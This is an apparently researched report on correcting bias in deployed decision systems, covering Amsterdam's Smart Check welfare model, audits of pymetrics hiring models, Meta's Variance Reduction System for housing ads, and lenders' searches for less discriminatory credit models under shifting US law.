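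Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was therefore much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. But its flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

The city chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. That share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that doesn't need investigating, which the table implies was 40.3% for non-Dutch applicants and 53.0% for Dutch ones. To match the Dutch share of 13.70%, the city would have had to cut the non-Dutch false positive rate to 34% (13.70 divided by 40.3). Among applicants who didn't need investigating, non-Dutch ones would still have been about a third more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. The share wrongly flagged and the false positive rate are nearly equal when few applicants need investigating,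 but about half of the applicants in these data were labeled as needing it.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which institutions rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The original model had the opposite bias. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

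### Reweighting by nationality

The city corrected only for whether a person's nationality was Western or non-Western. Among training cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Kamiran and Calders' formula would shift the weights in the same directions if people with non-Western nationalities were labelled investigation-worthy at a higher rate than people with Western ones.

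After the correction, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the Western and non-Western groups in testing, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in its public register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

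Reweighting widened other disparities. Flags against non-Dutch applicants had already been right more often than flags against Dutch applicants, and that gap grew. One would expect this when a model flags fewer non-Dutch applicants and more Dutch ones, because it drops the weakest cases from the first group and adds weaker cases from the second. Lighthouse calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. When base rates differ, these measures can't all be equal unless the model is perfect, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

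The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and reweighting by nationality also increased this difference. The city later said that its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who opposed the project, had warned city officials in a letter that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. A council of welfare recipients that the city consulted also objected, but the city went ahead with a live pilot.

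### The pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse, or from April to July, according to the city's register entry. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences for the people it flagged. The biases reappeared in the opposite direction:

| Who screened the applications | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
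|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also did not achieve its main purpose. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to be worth investigating than those the caseworkers flagged.

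Some team members wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. But the city couldn't say with confidence that it wasn't discriminating, and in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

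Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, who had shown a bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's own test. A data scientist who had worked on Smart Check objected that going back was also a decision, and that many criticisms of the model applied to the caseworkers too. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

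### Why the bias may have reversed

A change in the applicants is one plausible explanation. The model was trained on people the city had already chosen to investigate, but then scored everyone who applied. Weights remove the link between nationality and label only in the records used to calculate them. If the Dutch people who applied in 2023 differed in housing or income from those in the training cases, a correction that was right for the old records could go too far. The earlier test on ordinary applications should have revealed part of this problem, but those applications were more than a year old by the time of the pilot. Lighthouse doesn't compare the applicants in the two periods, so this explanation remains untested.

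The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. Suppose half of the training cases needed investigating and the scores were accurate for those cases. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of live applications need investigating, the same score gives odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9%. For a flag to mean at least a 56% chance among live applications, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true share may differ, but the threshold would have been too low for any share well below half.

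Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversal harder to explain. Changing the cut-off can reverse a gap. Suppose that, among people who don't need investigating, 20% of Dutch and 30% of non-Dutch applicants score above 0.8, while 50% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants score above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.8 then wrongly flags a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, while a cut-off of 0.5 wrongly flags a larger share of Dutch applicants. But Lighthouse's account doesn't indicate that the city lowered the cut-off between testing and the pilot. If the cut-off stayed the same, the gap could have reversed only if the scores had shifted.

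The labels are another weak point, because the city admitted that deciding what counted as investigation-worthy was open to interpretation. If investigators were more willing to apply the label to non-Dutch people, the shares of false flags in testing were equal only when measured against the investigators' own labels.

Subjective judgements could also have affected the pilot's results directly, because city staff decided which flags were mistaken, both in the pilot and among the caseworkers' decisions. The pilot's biases ran in the same direction as the caseworkers'. That may be a coincidence, but if staff dismissed flags against women and Dutch people more readily than other flags, both processes would appear biased against those groups.

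The decision to correct only for nationality explains why the model still had a gap between men and women, but not why that gap reversed. Reweighting by nationality could have affected the sexes indirectly, for example if most non-Western applicants were men, but it hadn't reversed the gap in testing. Because the nationality and sex gaps reversed together, a shared cause, such as a change in applicants or in how staff judged them, is at least as likely as overcorrection.

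Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications is a small number for comparing error rates. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%. A z-test gives $z = 1.4$, which isn't significant. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the same relative difference, $z$ would be 2.1, just past the conventional threshold for significance. Lighthouse published the underlying totals but no margins of error. It also compared the model's errors across eight characteristics, enough that one or two sizeable differences could easily arise by chance.

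The threshold is a good explanation for the excess of flags, but there isn't enough evidence to choose between the explanations for the reversal.

### Limits of the Amsterdam figures

European data-protection law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse individual records, so the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals. For each group, the totals showed how many people the model had correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly passed and wrongly passed.

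Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered these figures, and they largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same.

The totals count errors at only one cut-off, so outsiders can't recalculate the gaps at 0.7 or 0.94 to test the threshold explanation. The totals also cover each of the eight characteristics separately, so they can't be used to check de Zwart's concern about migrant women.

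The accounts disagree about how applications were screened during the pilot. MIT Technology Review reported that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the register, staff could still refer an application that the model had passed. The disagreement matters most for missed cases, which the city could have found only if someone looked at the applications the model didn't flag. It matters less for the share of people wrongly flagged, which depends only on the flagged applications.

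The register entry is the city's most accessible public account of Smart Check, but it isn't an evaluation. The city last changed it in September 2025. It marks the algorithm as out of use but still contains the favourable claims from before the pilot and gives none of the pilot's results.

### How pymetrics tested its hiring models

The pymetrics models don't use résumés or postcodes. Applicants play short computer games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability, and a model compares their play with that of people who already do the job well. The company's procedure in 2020 was:

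1. Collect game data from 50 to 100 of the employer's high-performing staff, and from a comparison sample of other players.
2. Train a model to tell the two sets of people apart.
3. Apply it to a separate test group of typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and race, with equal proportions from each group.
4. Divide the lowest group's pass rate by the highest group's. Do this at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores.
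5. If the ratio is below 0.8, look for another combination of inputs that predicts well and passes.

If no combination passed, pymetrics could ask the employer to reconsider which staff to use as examples. Otherwise it abandoned the model.

Pymetrics used group membership only to test finished models and choose between them, much like the hiring-tool developers Raghavan and Kim describe, who remove inputs and rebuild until a model passes. The company's method isn't reweighting in Kamiran and Calders' sense, because their weights depend on each training record's group and the pymetrics training data contained no demographic information. There is also no evidence that the company used an adversary.

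*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports a summer 2020 audit of this procedure. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper. To protect their independence, the auditors received the money before delivering their findings, kept their tests secret from the company and had the final say over what they published.

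The auditors read the source code and confirmed that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories. The models didn't use demographic data or obvious proxies. The auditors then tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data on high-performing staff, as a dishonest employer might. Every attempt failed because the search either found a combination of inputs that removed the bias or found no model that passed.

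They also checked what happened when players skipped games. The company filled each gap with the typical value for all players, and some racial groups had more gaps than others. Other ways of filling the gaps made little difference to the impact ratios.

The software allowed data scientists to release untested models. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

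Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but their audit was narrow. They had agreed in advance not to challenge the use of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They didn't assess whether the games predict job performance. Most importantly, they tested models only before deployment. The company said it regularly rechecked its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the auditors didn't examine those checks.

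### What happened to real applicants

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined the models in use through records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings. They counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. A person was unlikely to consider applicants below that level, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average.

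Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar finding.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as in US guidelines. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The average ratio across positions was 0.839 for Black applicants, still above the 0.8 threshold. But 136 of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants (17.6%) showed adverse impact.

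Some of those 136 could be false alarms, since hundreds of tests at the 5% significance level will produce many chance findings. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With 772 tests, the 100th smallest p-value is compared with 100/772 of 5%, or about 0.65%. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5% or less.

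After the correction, 82 positions remained, or 10.62%:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Additional recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

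Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, so a shortfall of 11,513 recommendations means that their recommendation rate averaged about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one.

An analysis combining race and sex, which the 2020 audit had excluded from its scope, found that Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The equivalent figure for Black men was 35.43%.

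### How pooling hides the gaps

Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor whose models recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The models could select men and women at the same overall rate while excluding one sex from each job.

Pooling can hide a disparity even if every position disadvantages the same group, provided that the groups apply to different jobs. Consider two invented positions:

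| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Position 2 | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 240 of 500 (48%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | Above 1 |

Group B's pass rate fails the four-fifths rule for both positions, yet B has the higher pooled rate because most of its members applied for the job with the higher pass rate. In the Berkeley admissions case, by contrast, the pooled figures showed a gap that did not appear within individual departments.

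Something similar happened in the pymetrics data. If Black applicants to the 82 positions had received recommendations at the same rate as the most selected group, their pooled rate would have risen by 7.45 points to about 60%, slightly above the white rate of 58.3%. Black applicants must therefore have done relatively well at other positions, applied more often to positions with high pass rates, or both. The pooled ratio of 0.90 combines those results with the large gaps at the 82 positions.

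The average of 0.839 has a different flaw. At each position, the researchers compare every group with whichever group did best there, and a small group may do best by luck. This lowers the ratios for every group, and even white applicants average 0.962. The tests for individual positions are better evidence of adverse impact than either overall figure.

Averaging by occupation can also miss adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, above the 0.8 threshold, but 16.7% of positions showed adverse impact after correction, compared with 3.1% in sales. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with averages below 0.8, at 0.646 for Black applicants and 0.790 for Asian applicants, and those averages come from just eight and ten positions, respectively.

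The result of an audit therefore depends on the level at which the auditor measures adverse impact. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the guidance's worked example as merging all the data, which could let a vendor pass with results like these. They recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position.

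### Why models that passed might still fail

The most likely reason is that applicant pools differ. The company tested its models on past players from its database, but people who apply for a particular job may play differently. Wilson and colleagues couldn't check how well the test group represented future applicants. The company also used some models for more than one job, with 555 models serving 1,746 positions in the later data, so a model that passed one test could then screen several different pools.

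Cut-offs may also have contributed. The company tested models at the 50th and 70th percentiles, but employers could choose other cut-offs or ask for changes to the test itself. Bommasani and colleagues used the company's recommended cut-off of 0.5 throughout, so their results may not match what every employer saw.

If developers keep retraining a model and testing it on the same people, they could also end up choosing a version that passed by luck. With about 2,000 people in each of five racial or ethnic groups, though, the margin of error on an impact ratio of 0.8 would be about plus or minus 0.06. A model with a true ratio of 0.77 could therefore pass, but not one with a true ratio of 0.5.

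Missing data make the extent of the problem uncertain. About 60% of applicants in the later study had no recorded race, partly because some employers didn't let pymetrics ask. The researchers think they underestimated total adverse impact, because they couldn't count affected applicants who hadn't given their race and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had given theirs. They would also have missed gaps at positions with few applicants, where even a ratio below 0.8 may not be statistically significant. But at any one position, the people who gave their race may have done better or worse than the rest of their group, so the measured ratio could be too high or too low.

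Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell whether any employer had broken the law, because they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and didn't know whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They also didn't know whom the employers finally hired.

### The missing comparison

Neither case isolates the effect of the correction, because no uncorrected model ran alongside the corrected one. In Amsterdam, the original model might have wrongly flagged more people in the pilot than the reweighted version did, or it might have been less biased. Comparing the pilot with earlier tests can't show whether either is true, because the applicants and the people judging them may also have changed.

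Scoring the pilot applications with both models would have helped, but the city would also have needed to know which flags were right. Investigators would have had to examine every application that either model flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to find missed cases. They could have done this without knowing which model had flagged an application or letting the extra checks affect anyone's benefits, as in the city's first test. If both models had shown a bias against Dutch applicants, the cause would probably have been a change in the applicants or the judgements, whereas if only the reweighted model had shown it, the cause would probably have been the weights.

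The pymetrics records also lack results from uncorrected models. Adverse impact against Black applicants appeared at 10.62% of positions, so the procedure didn't prevent it, but without retraining the figure might have been 11% or 30%. The US experiment on which Gao and colleagues modelled their audit used about 83,000 applications and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. That experiment covered entry-level jobs and a mixture of human and automated screening, so it can't show how uncorrected pymetrics models would have performed.

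A direct comparison would be easier here than in Amsterdam, because adverse impact depends only on recommendations and group membership, so nobody has to judge whether each recommendation was right. The models also always give the same score for the same game data. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of 1,000 applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. If the company had kept the versions it rejected during retraining, it could score past applicants with those too and count the positions for which each version's adverse impact ratio would have been below four-fifths.

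## Advertising and lending systems under legal pressure

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its housing ad system under a court order, whereas Amsterdam and pymetrics chose to correct their models. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act, partly by using algorithms that relied on protected attributes to decide who saw housing ads. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the federal government's first case under that Act about algorithmic bias. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the company agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and build what it called a Variance Reduction System.

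### How the Variance Reduction System works

Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, but Meta's delivery system decides which of those people actually see it. The Variance Reduction System compares the two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads in that time count for more. For each group $g$, let $e_g$ be its share of all the ads displayed to the eligible audience in those 30 days, and $d_g$ its share of the displays of the ad in question. The variance is

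$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

Variance here means the smallest share of the ad's displays that Meta would have to move from one group to another to make the two distributions match, which differs from the usual statistical meaning. Meta calculates it separately for sex, which users report in their profiles, and for race, which it estimates with BISG.

Suppose the invented lender advertises mortgages, which count as housing ads, and groups A and B each account for half of the eligible displays. Meta shows the ad 620 times to A and 380 times to B. The variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12, or 12%. Moving 120 of the 1,000 displays from A to B would reduce it to zero.

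The system narrows the gap by changing bids. When several ads compete for a place on someone's screen, Meta ranks them by

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to click on the ad or otherwise respond to it. Meta usually sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. With a bid of 5, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.05, the lender's ad has a total value of 0.15 and loses to a rival worth 0.18. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.5, the value rises to 0.20 and the lender's ad wins.

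A machine-learning module decides whether to raise or lower each bid. According to Imana and colleagues, it receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the variance, but not the viewer's race or sex. To narrow a racial gap, it has to learn which summaries should get a higher bid. This works only if the summaries carry information about race, so the correction also depends on proxies.

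The system counteracts skew during ad delivery, and the model that predicts clicks can stay as skewed as before. It uses neither reweighting, which would change the weights of training records, nor adversarial debiasing, which would train an adversary to guess the viewer's group. Meta's results are therefore evidence about adjusting decisions after the model is trained, and they can't show how well the two training methods work.

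### The targets and the official reviewer

The settlement didn't require Meta to keep every ad below a limit. It set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance was no more than 10% or 5%. These targets rose in three stages during 2023, as the Justice Department (2023) told the court. The table gives the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 displays, with the coverage Meta achieved in three of its four-month reporting periods:

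| Attribute and limit | First target | Achieved, first period | Final target | Achieved, Sept–Dec 2023 | Achieved, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

For all ads with at least 300 displays, the final targets were slightly lower, such as 80.1% for race at the 10% limit.

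Meta beat every target, but a 10% limit permits large disparities. If the invented lender's ad was shown 600 times to A and 400 times to B, its variance would be 10%, although the ratio of displays would be 0.67, well below four-fifths. The limit is even looser for small groups. If a minority accounts for 12% of eligible displays and receives 2% of an ad's displays, the variance is again 10%, although the minority has lost five-sixths of its share. In mid-2024, about one in seven of the larger housing ads still exceeded the 10% limit for race.

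Using eligible displays as the baseline also builds in differences in how much people use the platform. If groups A and B are the same size but members of A see twice as many ads, an ad can be shown to A twice as often as to B and still have a variance of zero.

The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's figures. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse's report, confirmed that Meta had met all its targets from May to August 2024. Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but this mainly confirms Meta's arithmetic, because Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Guidehouse had no data on individual users from the reporting period, so it used artificial data to test other parts of the procedure.

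Those tests showed that coverage depended on how Meta converted probabilities of race into categories. Meta used a cut-off of 50%, which Guidehouse accepted because researchers and regulators also use it. But the invented lender's figures showed that a commonly used cut-off can still be inaccurate.

Guidehouse also examined a fault in how Meta sampled eligible audiences. For ads that ran between November 24 and December 31, 2023, about one sample in ten contained fewer than three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated how much this could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would still have met its targets, though by only 1.3 points for race at the 10% limit.

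### Paired campaigns with and without the system

Some ads would have met the limits without any correction, so coverage alone doesn't show the system's effect. Imana and colleagues measured that effect by running each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They drew audiences from North Carolina voter records, balanced by race and sex, and spent $20 on each ad over 24 hours. Combining six ads, three audiences and two attributes gave 36 pairs.

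The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 relevant pairs without the system, and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Even without the system, the variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs, or 83%, close to the 84.5% that the settlement eventually required for larger ads. If the results for ordinary housing ads were similar, meeting the targets for sex required little improvement, but six ads are too few to establish this.

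The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system turned on. This compares the ads with their own average, which may make the system look better than it is. The raw audience figures are more convincing. The share of the hair-product ad's delivery that went to Black users was 60–65% without the system and fell to 43–44% for all three audiences with it.

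Ads with the correction system turned on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Both figures measure the same effect, since spreading a fixed budget over a tenth fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%. The two versions of each ad were shown to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. They could therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers, but that difference is unlikely to explain a consistent pattern.

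The groups that lost access varied, and in four of the six pairs for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups after the correction. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also warns that Meta could meet its targets by "leveling down", or reducing the better-served group's access without improving anyone else's. The settlement allowed this because it measured balance by the number of displays, not the number of people reached. If men and women were equally represented in the eligible audience, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

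Because every ad counted equally, Meta could also have met the 81% target for race while leaving its largest ads uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data. The largest 19% of those ads accounted for 78.9% of all displays. The researchers don't claim that Meta exploited this loophole, but they recommend setting separate targets for ads of different sizes to close it.

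Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seemed to have less effect on them. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its displays went to Black users, and the variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one ad, with three audiences, but the result is a reason not to assume that Meta held job and credit ads to the standard the court had set for housing.

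The researchers also tried a simpler approach, dividing each $20 budget equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women and running a separate campaign for each group. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person. The system's higher cost therefore came from Meta's design and wasn't necessary for balance. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of displays, and this approach openly sorts people by race and sex. Meta doesn't let housing advertisers select an audience by sex, so it would have to divide the budget for them, using its own estimates of race.

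### The end of court oversight

Under the settlement, Meta's duty to run the system and submit to outside review was due to end on June 27, 2026, as was the government's promise not to sue over the original allegations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, shows no extension.

It is unclear whether Meta kept the system running. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still prohibits housing, job and financial advertisers from targeting people by sex or postcode and from using Lookalike Audiences. Those rules apply to advertisers, so they don't show how Meta delivers the ads. According to the tracking site ConductAtlas, a related help page barely changed between late June and August 1, which suggests that the targeting rules stayed in place after the deadline.

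Anyone with an advertising account could repeat the paired campaigns to check whether Meta's system still reduces skew. The original 36 pairs had a combined budget of $1,440. If ads declared as housing now showed the same skew as undeclared ones, that would probably mean Meta had switched the system off or weakened it.

The Justice Department has less reason to press Meta than it did in 2022. Its lawyers objected to changes meant to alter the racial balance in employment, and the department had required Meta's system to make that kind of change for housing ads.

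### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Lenders can also correct a disparity by choosing a different model. Because a less discriminatory alternative can decide a disparate-impact case, some lenders search for one before they deploy a model:

1. Train many models on the same records, varying the inputs, settings or correction method.
2. Measure each model's accuracy and impact ratio on applications not used in training.
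3. Plot accuracy against impact ratio, and discard any model that another beats on both.
4. Choose from the remaining models and check the choice on fresh data.

Suppose the invented lender now has records of repayment as well as more inputs, and its search produces these results:

| Model | AUC for repayment | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 0.62 |
| Same inputs, different settings | 0.781 | 0.66 |
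| District removed | 0.770 | 0.71 |
| Weak adversary | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| Strong adversary | 0.751 | 0.86 |

The lender can discard the current model, because different settings give a slightly higher AUC and a better impact ratio. It can also discard the model without district, because the one trained with a weak adversary does better on both measures. The choice among the other three depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. Only the model trained with the strong adversary has a ratio above four-fifths, and its AUC is 0.030 lower than that of the most accurate model.

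Adversarial debiasing is useful here because varying the adversary's strength can produce many candidate models, each with a different balance between accuracy and disparity. The lender needs only one with a better balance than its current model, so the method can help even though the adversary rarely removes every trace of group membership.

Small differences on the plot may be due to chance. If the test data contain 4,000 loans, of which 600 defaulted, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.78 is about plus or minus 0.023. Comparing two models on the same loans is more precise, but the 0.005 difference in AUC between the most accurate model and the one trained with a weak adversary could still be noise. A lender that tries hundreds of models will also find some that look good by luck, so it needs fresh data for the final check.

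Past loans can also mislead, because the lender only knows whether the people it approved repaid. A less discriminatory model would approve some people whom the old model refused. The comparison depends most on these people, but the records don't show whether they would have repaid. The true loss of accuracy could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears on the plot.

Most US lenders also have to estimate race, and these estimates can lead them to rank models incorrectly. In the earlier comparison of the invented lender's officers with a hypothetical second lender, a search based on weighted estimates would have selected the officers' decisions, although the officers' true gap was nearly four times the second lender's.

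### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Lenders and civil rights advocates disagree about when an alternative is good enough that a lender should adopt it. Sharma of Upstart notes an argument that lenders need not adopt an alternative that fails their "business objective", however they define it. If two groups differ in creditworthiness, a model that improves the impact ratio but lowers accuracy could fail that test. On the strictest version of this view, the invented lender could reject the weak adversary over a difference of 0.005 that might not be real.

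The argument is stronger when the lender can show what the lost accuracy would cost. If an alternative raised the share of money lost to default by 0.1 percentage points on $100 million of loans, it would cost the lender $100,000. A court could weigh that sum against the number of additional approvals. A small difference in AUC is harder to weigh, because the same difference can cost a lot or almost nothing, depending on where the lender sets its cut-off.

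In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a markedly lower rate than white applicants, and it looked for less discriminatory alternatives. The monitorship ended with the firm and Upstart unable to agree on what would make an alternative viable.

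The monitor's work is stronger evidence about disparities than a company's own figures, because an outside firm measured them. But testing possible replacements on past data doesn't show how a corrected model performs with new applicants. To learn that, a lender would need the side-by-side comparison that was missing in Amsterdam. It would also have to approve a random sample of the applicants whom only one of the two models would accept, and track their repayments.

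Other evidence on lending is weaker. Alcarva's test of adversarial debiasing was offline, and some of its figures contradict each other. Sharma mentions adversarial debiasing as a way to find alternatives, but says this is not a description of what Upstart or its partners do. Vendors' claims about their own products deserve the most caution. A vendor can choose which clients, dates and measures to report, and an increase in minority approvals may reflect a decision to lend more to everyone. To show the effect of the correction itself, a vendor would have to compare the models with and without it on the same applicants and at the same overall approval rate.

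### Whether using race in training is disparate treatment

A lender can use race at different points in its search. It can train every model without race and use race only to compare their results, much as pymetrics did. Adversarial debiasing uses race during training, so race helps determine the weight on every input. Setting separate cut-offs by race goes further, because it uses race in each decision.

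Defenders of adversarial debiasing emphasize that the finished model doesn't need race as an input. Lenders make many choices when they build a model, and they can choose between neutral rules by considering how each affects different groups. If the lender's first model relied on proxies for race, the adversary may reduce race's influence on the result.

Critics reply that the training procedure rewards the model for changing outcomes by race. An applicant who would have qualified under the most accurate model could lose a loan because the lender wanted a different racial balance. Removing race from the final inputs doesn't change that purpose. By the reasoning of the Justice Department's lawyers, even a lender that uses race only to choose between finished models could be discriminating intentionally.

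In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the closest Supreme Court case, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates had done better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it. A lender that runs its search before deployment can argue that it is designing a test, whereas replacing a working model because too few minority applicants passed is more like what New Haven did.

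*Ricci* was about employment, so it doesn't settle the question for lenders. Under its reasoning, a lender would also struggle to justify correcting a model as a way to avoid disparate-impact liability, now that federal regulators reject that liability for most credit. The lender would have a better argument for mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act also covers, or in a state whose own law prohibits unjustified disparate impact.

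### Regulation B and the states

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. According to NCLC, a consumer-law organization, the regulation had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator responsible for the regulation, removed that test in a final rule published on April 22, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The change, which NCLC opposes, took effect on July 21. The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and put new restrictions on credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups.

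By spring 2026, before it changed the rule, the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender is unlikely to leave such evidence if its model disadvantages a group through proxies that nobody chose deliberately.

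Two groups of plaintiffs are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. BLDS provides statistical analysis to financial institutions and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). Firms that help lenders test models could lose business if lenders no longer fear disparate-impact claims. That is a reason to seek independent evidence for what such firms report about their products, though it doesn't make their legal argument wrong.

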